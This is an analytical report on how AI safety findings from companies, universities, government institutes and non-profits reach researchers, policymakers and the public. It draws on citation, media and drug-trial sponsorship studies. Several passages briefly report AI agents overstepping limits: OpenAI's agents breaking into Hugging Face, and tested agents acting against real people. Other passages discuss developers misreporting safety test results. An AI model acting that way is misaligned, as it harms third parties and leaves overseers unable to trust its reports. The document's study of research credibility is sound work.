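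If AI policy follows the same pattern, a finding is most likely to reach officials when another public body publishes it. That would favour the UK AI Security Institute over a university laboratory with far more citations. RAND falls in the smallest group, though 9% is a large share given how few such organisations there are compared with government agencies.

*Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) found that most of the research cited in AI policy documents came from prestigious journals such as Nature and Science. Safety researchers mostly publish at conferences, as preprints or on company websites. Policymakers either miss much of this work or learn about it in ways that don't show up in their citations.

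Which research reaches policymakers also depends on individual scientists. In *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025) traced 230,737 papers, on all subjects, that intergovernmental organisations had cited between 2015 and 2023. A small group of scientists, many of whom write papers together, dominated the citations. A better result from a researcher outside such a group may still not reach the people drafting policy documents.

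*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight, including one called "Insiders' Perspectives", that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that their accounts of what AI is and what it will do made some kinds of regulation seem impractical or even un-American. She is a firm critic of the industry, and some readers will reject her interpretation, but they can check the count against the public witness lists. The count covers only one subcommittee, and industry witnesses don't all want the same thing.

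Much influence on policy is never cited. For example, RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI became known only because reporters uncovered it. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes companies lobbying, retaliating against critics and, as one of their most common methods, trying to persuade officials that regulation stifles innovation. A count of citations in official documents would therefore understate the reach of both RAND and the companies by an unknown amount.

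Evidence on whether AI helps novices make biological weapons is one example, though only one, of how findings reach an official report. Developers' statements that their tests could not rule out such help reached governments through the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Hong and colleagues' trial was much stronger evidence about what people can do in a laboratory, but its null result came out two weeks too late for the report.

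The same report lists the organisations that reviewed it, including 18 companies (among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and about 30 civil society organisations (among them RAND). Reviewers can point out work that the writers have missed, but most university researchers were not invited to review the report. The list doesn't show whose comments changed the text.

### The public

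Most people who hear about AI safety research hear about it from journalists or social media. Färber and Tampakis measured online attention with a score from the company Altmetric, which combines mentions in news stories, policy documents, blogs and social media. Company papers averaged 28.6, university papers 12.0 and joint papers 12.9, but the median for each group was 3. As with citations, a few papers get most of the attention. One company paper scored 3,051, and without it the company average falls to about 18.

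Studies of newspapers find that companies also supply much of the subject matter. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarises research on eight months of coverage in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. According to the Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, 33% of the people and organisations the articles used as sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. Those figures are from 2018, when far fewer readers had used a chatbot.

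Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found an even larger share in the New York Times, where 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. The other 33% came from government, universities, civil society and everywhere else. The newspaper typically used company insiders as experts on what a technology could do, and presented outsiders as sceptics. Readers may therefore take a company's claim about safety as information and a university's criticism as opinion, even when the university has the better evidence.

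News coverage in Brazil and Canada follows the same pattern as in Britain and the United States. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that much of the coverage repeated companies' announcements, especially in specialist technology outlets. The Conversation's *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* reported that Canadian newspapers echoed the enthusiasm of business and of the government, which had committed more than C$1 billion to AI. Public money therefore doesn't guarantee sceptical press coverage, since a government may have an industry to promote.

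Only a few academics reach the public often. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites an earlier study of 30 years of British and American coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. Deadlines give journalists a reason to call scholars whose names they already know.

All these studies concern AI in general. No study seems to have compared how often the press reports companies' safety claims with how often it reports safety findings from universities or governments. The radio station WDBO's story on the misuse of Claude is one example of a company's claims reaching a general audience directly, but it would take a systematic comparison to establish whether government findings get the same treatment.

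### What gives companies their reach

Companies' greater resources help explain whose findings reach researchers, policymakers and the public. *Study*, Eastwood's article for MIT's business school, summarises a 2023 paper in Science by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. Companies produced the largest AI model of the year 96% of the time, and their models were on average 29 times larger than those of universities. About 70% of people with a doctorate in AI took jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. In 2021, US agencies other than the Defense Department gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research, as much as Google had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

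Companies can run studies that need more computing power than universities can afford, and studies that need access to models only the companies have. Only OpenAI could replay its staff's coding tasks on an unreleased model, so anyone who uses the result has to cite OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues propose to reduce this advantage by having companies give outsiders access to records of how people use their systems. Verified academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies would need legal protection to agree to this, because the records could help people sue them.

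Papers about products also attract citations, for reasons that may have little to do with their findings. Google's 2018 paper on BERT, an early language model, had more than 15,000 citations in Färber and Tampakis' data. Many researchers used BERT, and researchers normally cite the source of a tool. Companies also define many of the tests that others use to compare models, and Ahmed worries that young researchers will work on whatever those tests measure.

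Publicity has a stronger effect on the public than on researchers. When a developer publishes safety results on the day it releases a model, journalists covering the release see them too. A university has no product launch to draw journalists to its findings. According to the Brazilian study, reporters short of time also rely on material from public relations agencies because it is easy to use.

It is harder to tell how much of the lead comes from better research. Färber and Tampakis found no such lead in electrical engineering, where company papers averaged 7.4 citations and university papers 8.3. Company researchers therefore don't seem to be better at getting attention in general, so something about AI must explain the difference. The most likely explanations are the companies' computing power, data and models. Selection may also matter, because companies can withhold weaker or more sensitive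 results. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cite reporting that the company may be withholding research for competitive reasons.

### Citations, correctness and use

A simple citation count doesn't distinguish between authors who relied on a paper, listed it as background or set out to refute it. In AI safety research, for example, researchers who showed that sparse autoencoders often did worse than simpler tools cited the papers that had promoted the method, so each reported failure made those papers look more influential.

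Google DeepMind published its negative result on sparse autoencoders as a forum post, a format that most citation databases handle badly or leave out. OpenAlex, the database behind several of these studies, contained no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues had to collect them from the company's website. Blog posts, system cards and incident reports are among the main ways people share safety failures, so citation counts are least reliable for the findings that are hardest to publish.

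People can also use a finding without citing it in a paper. An engineer who reads about a broken filter and repairs a similar one may never write about it. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels in its safety framework, and that use would matter just as much if no academic had cited the RAND report. Someone who publishes a test may also never learn whether any company uses it, as one of Li and colleagues' interviewees found.

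A better measure of whether findings are used would start with the safeguards. Developers could list in each system card the outside findings that led them to change a model, a test or a rule, and those they tried without success. This would take a few lines, and researchers in universities and government institutes could see whether their work had made a difference.

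## Whose findings deserve belief, and whose get it?

Even if developers listed every outside finding they had used, some of those findings would be wrong. One reason to doubt a finding is that its funder wanted a particular answer. The evidence on how much this matters is far better in medicine than in AI.

### Sponsorship in medicine

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers can measure the effect of this funding because most trial reports declare who paid, and trials in the same field are often similar enough to pool. Cochrane, an organisation that combines medical evidence, published the main summary, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, in 2017. This review of drug and medical device studies covers 75 papers, which had compared more than 8,000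 trials.

| Outcome | Company-sponsored studies relative to others | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on benefits favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

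A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in company-sponsored studies. For example, if 60% of other studies had favourable results on benefits, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of company-sponsored studies did. The harms figure is too uncertain to support any conclusion.

Company-sponsored studies were no worse on most standard checks of method, such as how they assigned patients to groups, and did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). Cochrane therefore concluded that the bias enters in ways these checks miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reported that the reviewers listed several, including the choice of question, the design, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. For example, a trial could pass every check but compare the company's drug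 with too low a dose of a rival's.

The review's senior author, Lisa Bero, called the evidence definitive. That is a little strong, since the review rates the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Companies may also sponsor trials of drugs they have good reason to expect to work. But that would not explain why conclusions matched results less often in company-sponsored studies than in others.

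More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The paper's odds ratio of 2.9 makes this difference sound larger than it is, since 92% is only about 1.15 times 80%. Readers could get the full protocol, which sets out what the researchers planned to do, for 359 of the 409 trials, but the data needed to check the results for only 5.

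### How much of this applies to AI?

Sponsorship may work differently in early research. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that researchers know less about the effects of company money on basic science than on clinical trials. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) pooled 49 animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, and found the opposite effect. The average benefit was 1.99 standard deviations in studies without company money and 0.73 in studies with some.

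The conclusions, however, favoured the drug more often in studies with company money (18 of 19) than in those without it (21 of 28), although chance could explain that difference. Krauth and colleagues suggest that companies benefit from modest estimates in animal studies, which help them avoid wasting money on human trials that fail, and from high estimates in human trials, which help get a drug approved. But companies were the sole funders of only three of the 63 studies the review covered.

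AI developers' incentives probably change in a similar way when they publish. A developer deciding whether a filter is good enough benefits from a strict test, since users will find the flaws anyway. When it publishes, it benefits from favorable results. The private result may therefore deserve more belief than the public summary, unless the team running the test is under pressure to meet a release date. A developer can also benefit from exaggerating a danger, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful.

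Nobody can simply apply Cochrane's 1.27 to AI safety. A comparable figure would require many company-funded and independent tests of the same models, and outsiders rarely get to test a frontier model before its release. AI companies also often build the model, design the test, run it and write the report, which gives them more opportunities for bias than a company that pays a hospital to run a trial.

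Companies can also affect research done elsewhere. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 paper by Abdalla and Abdalla, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which likens big technology companies to the tobacco industry as a threat to academic integrity. Even if nobody falsifies a result, a professor who depends on a company for grants or computing time may avoid questions that would annoy it, and readers of the professor's papers couldn't tell.

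Companies can fairly reply that they have the models, data and staff that safety research needs, so research without them would miss much of what matters. They can also reply that they have published results against their own interest. Google DeepMind reported that an interpretability method it had invested in heavily did worse than a simple one, and OpenAI disclosed that it had broken its own rule on grading models' reasoning. These cases show that company researchers can publish bad news, but the companies chose which cases to disclose.

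Naming a study's funder helps readers only a little. Of the 47 statin studies that named a sponsor, 45 did not report whether the sponsor had been involved in the work. In their trial of AI help in the laboratory, Hong and colleagues gave readers more information by describing what their funders could and couldn't decide.

### Can other people repeat the results?

A finding from a source with a conflict of interest can still deserve belief if other people get the same result. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, examined whether papers give others what they need to try. They used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, and 52,328 of these reported experiments. For each one, the model recorded whether the paper provided seven things:

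- code
- public data
- an outline of the algorithm
- the way the researchers divided their data
- the hardware
- the software versions
- the settings of the experiment

The share of papers with both code and public data rose from 11% to 64%. From this, Coakley and colleagues estimate that other teams could reproduce 64% of the papers from 2024, up from 28% in 2014. They did not rerun any experiments. They took their success rates from an earlier study, in which a team reproduced 86% of papers with code and data and 33% of papers with data alone. For 2024, the calculation is:

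64% × 0.86 + 27% × 0.33 ≈ 64%

The remaining 9% of papers used private data and count as zero. The 86% rate comes from only 6 successes in 7 attempts, and the 33% rate from 5 in 15, so the true rates could plausibly be as low as 49% and 15% or as high as 97% and 58%. The 2024 estimate would be about 35% with the low rates and about 78% with the high ones. It is well established that sharing has grown, but the proportion of papers that could be reproduced remains uncertain.

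Coakley and colleagues also compared papers that had at least one company author with purely academic papers, once for each of the seven items at each conference in each year. Company papers were ahead in 200 of the 378 comparisons and academic papers in 177, with one tie, which is consistent with chance. However, academic papers were better documented until 2017, and company papers have been better documented since 2018.

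This is good evidence against the common belief that company researchers share less than academics in conference papers. It is weaker evidence about the companies themselves, because a professor's paper with a single Google co-author counts as a company paper. Coakley and colleagues note that the share of papers with a company author has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021, so the papers that still appear may be those that companies were happy to share. The study covers AI research in general and leaves out system cards, where developers make many of their most important safety claims.

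### Navaie's pilot and code

Navaie's pilot, which found no independent verification in ten papers, covered alignment papers specifically. Navaie also checked the papers for four other practices.

| Practice | Papers, out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 | 0–28% |
| Openness about materials and methods | 1 | 2–40% |
| Complete reporting of results | 1 | 2–40% |
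| Worst-case or adversarial testing | 4 | 17–69% |
| Discussion of remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 | 60–98% |

Other teams usually replicate a result after its publication, so the original paper can't cite the replication. The pilot's zero therefore shows that authors rarely get their claims checked before they publish, but it does not show that nobody checks them later. A larger study is under way, with at least 30 papers and two people classifying each instead of one.

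Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on eight principles. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but in the accompanying table it averages 0.75 to 1 in three of the four groups. Its average across all eight papers is about 0.6, closer to "partial" than to "absent". All eight papers did score zero on two other principles, full reporting (which includes null results and conflicts of interest) and structured accounts of uncertainty.

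The eight principles form a proposed code of practice for safety research, which also includes a sliding scale of duties and the disclosure ladder for sensitive material. A researcher with an early idea would only have to label guesses as guesses, keep a simple list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A researcher whose claim might justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight principles, including a check by an independent team that tries to prove the claim wrong.

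Two of the measures against cheating are especially useful. A lottery would pick which important claims an outside team has to test, so authors could not offer only their safest work for checking. Authors would also have to list any privileges outsiders lack, such as access to an unreleased model, so readers could quickly see which results nobody else could have obtained.

Navaie expects few companies to adopt the code unless conferences, funders or regulators require it. He also suggests that funders reserve 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. For the UK's £27 million Alignment Project, this would be £1.35–2.7 million, or three to six average-sized grants. That seems modest, but nobody has yet tested whether papers that follow the code are right more often.

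### Should NeurIPS require reproducible safety claims?

Vishwarupe and colleagues would begin with the claims that matter most, which they argue AI research holds to lower standards than less important ones. Researchers who report a score on a standard image-recognition test usually share their code, model and test, but a developer who concludes that a new model poses little risk to society often gives no traceable method.

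Their proposed rule for NeurIPS, which includes the confidential panel for dangerous evidence, distinguishes measurements ("the model refused 94% of harmful prompts") from judgements ("the model is safe enough to release"). The rule would apply when authors use measurements to support such a judgement about a frontier model, or when they report tests of certain dangerous abilities, such as autonomous hacking, whatever the tests found. They would have to state which version of the model they tested, in what setting and with which safeguards switched on.

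Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example of a paper with three claims about one model:

1. New training raises refusals on a public test from 71% to 94%. The authors publish everything needed to repeat this test.
2. The model gives no more than a set level of help with weapons of mass destruction on 2,400 private prompts. The panel inspects the prompts and the scoring.
3. Incidents did not escalate during 90 days of use. The authors cannot show anyone the records, so this claim may appear only as background.

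NeurIPS would add five questions to its author checklist in the first year, try out the panel in the second, and introduce public labels and penalties in the third. It could reject a paper if the author asked for confidential review in bad faith.

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that outsiders could review the most important evidence confidentially even if, as some critics would say, it is too dangerous to release. They say this kind of review already works elsewhere, for example in medical ethics boards that see private patient data. To address concerns about possible leaks by reviewers, the proposal includes a log of who has seen the evidence.

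A more serious objection is that developers don't need NeurIPS and could publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that developers want the prestige of peer review, and that refusing to show evidence even in private would itself be informative. Their answer is probably right for research papers, but much less so for release decisions. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on the day it began releasing the model, and no conference could have reviewed it in time. The rule would improve research on safety methods more than it would improve the claims companies make at release.

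Critics could also say that a repeatable laboratory result may not hold in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this, and want authors to state how the two settings differ so that readers can allow for it.

The first year of the plan may achieve little. Coakley and colleagues found that after the five conferences introduced reproducibility checklists or guidelines, documentation improved faster than before in only 15 of 35 comparisons, no more than chance would produce. The plan's later penalties matter more, because an author can tick a box without changing anything else.

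### Access against independence

The people who know a model best usually have the most to gain from a favourable report. The table compares the typical strengths and weaknesses of each type of organisation.

| Source | Access to models | Financial stake | Who can block publication | Outside review | Record of correcting or admitting errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Full, including unreleased models and internal logs | Sells the model | The company, within the limits of disclosure laws | By invitation | OpenAI replaced incorrect health scores for Astra after 19 days |
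| Government institute | Unreleased models, if the developer agrees | None in sales, but politicians set its budget | Officials; sometimes the developer | Usually internal; some joint tests with other countries | The UK institute reported that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations |
| RAND-type contractor | Mostly released models | Needs future contracts and gifts | Clients, for work they commission; otherwise the contractor | Specialists from outside the project, whom the contractor chooses | RAND followed worrying early observations on biological weapons with a null result |
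| University | Mostly released models | Grants and careers, sometimes with company money | Normally nobody outside the team; a company partner may have a say | Peer reviewers, who rarely rerun experiments | Depends mainly on other researchers repeating the work |
| Philanthropy-funded non-profit | Varies; METR has seen unreleased models and private records | Needs donors, and sometimes free access to models | The non-profit; companies can withhold private evidence | Varies | MIRI announced that its main secret project had largely failed |

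The last column gives examples, not rates. A source with no known corrections may have made few mistakes, or nobody may have been able to look for them.

An example with invented numbers shows how access and independence trade off. A safeguard has a 50% chance of working. Its developer has full access, so the developer's test is right 95% of the time, but the developer presents 30% of its failed tests as successes, for instance by switching to a more flattering measure. An outsider with limited access is right 80% of the time and reports whatever it finds.

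| Report | Chance that the report is right |
|---|---|
| Developer says the safeguard works | 74% |
| Outsider says the safeguard works | 80% |
| Developer says the safeguard fails | 95% |
| Outsider says the safeguard fails | 80% |

The developer's bad news is more credible than the outsider's, but its good news is less credible. So OpenAI's admission that its agents broke into Hugging Face is more credible than its claim that better monitoring would have caught them more than a day earlier. The developer's good news would also be more credible than the outsider's if the developer presented fewer than 20% of its failed tests as successes, because its test is much better.

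An outsider with the developer's full access and no reason to flatter it would be right 95% of the time, whether it reported a success or a failure. METR comes closest to being such an outsider, but it depends on companies' permission, which affected how it wrote up the Hugging Face break-in.

A legal right of access, like the European Commission's, would help with this conflict, because testers have less reason to soften their findings if a company can't shut them out. Bo and colleagues suggest another arrangement, in which non-profits act as go-betweens. A company would share data on how people use its models, the non-profit would shield the research from commercial influence, and academics would study the data under independent ethical supervision. This could work for questions about users, but a company that dislikes the findings could still stop sharing data.

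Independent researchers are also short of money. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that losing a grant had ended a planned study of about $300,000 on how people interact with AI. Another estimated that a paper based only on computer experiments costs less than $1,000. Academics can therefore afford to run computer experiments independently, but often can't afford studies that need hundreds of people.

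### Whom do experts and the public believe?

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, recruiting mostly from attendees of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They mainly wanted to know how researchers view studies with human participants, but the interviews also touched on company research.

Five of the 17 interviewees were concerned about companies' influence on research or the rigour and neutrality of what companies publish. A policy manager at a non-profit objected to the common assumption that "the AI labs have the best scientists, so they know what they're talking about". The manager thought companies had business reasons to make their models look extremely robust. The only interviewee who worked in industry was among those concerned about commercial influence.

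University research doesn't automatically win specialists' trust either. One student suspected that people in AI safety were prejudiced against academics because they believed much of the good work had come from outside academia. A governance researcher wanted companies that do risky research to behave more like universities.

These interviews show what some specialists worry about, but not how many share the worry. Bo and colleagues did not ask survey respondents to rate their trust in companies, governments or universities. About 71% of the respondents worked in academia, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that too few came from industry. The 17 interviewees had also volunteered to talk about human research, so they probably valued it more than most of their colleagues did.

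The survey does show that specialists judge evidence partly by its method. Respondents rated methods for studying four risks, including loss of skills and human extinction. Researchers who study AI's effects on society preferred studies with people to methods such as automated tests, and this preference was significantly weaker among technical researchers. One technical interviewee thought qualitative evidence was perhaps "easier to manipulate" than numbers. A careful interview study from an independent university could therefore fail to convince the engineers who build the models, even if they had no objection to who wrote it.

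Most members of the public can't judge a study's methods, so they have to decide whom to believe. General survey questions about trust in AI companies are a poor guide to those decisions, because someone who distrusts a company may still believe it when it admits to a break-in. Researchers could learn more by showing randomly chosen groups the same finding about AI risk and changing only whether it is attributed to a company, a government institute or a university. If 60% believed the finding when it was attributed to a university and 40% when it was attributed to a company, the 20-point difference would be due to the named source.

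The researchers could then repeat the experiment with a finding that later proved false. If 60% still believed the university and 40% the company, people would be relying on reputation rather than evidence. Another version could describe two companies, one that has reported three safety failures and one that has reported none. If people trusted the second company more, as the criticism of Anthropic after its report to the Philadelphia police suggests they might, openness would reduce trust in a company even when it made the company's findings more credible.
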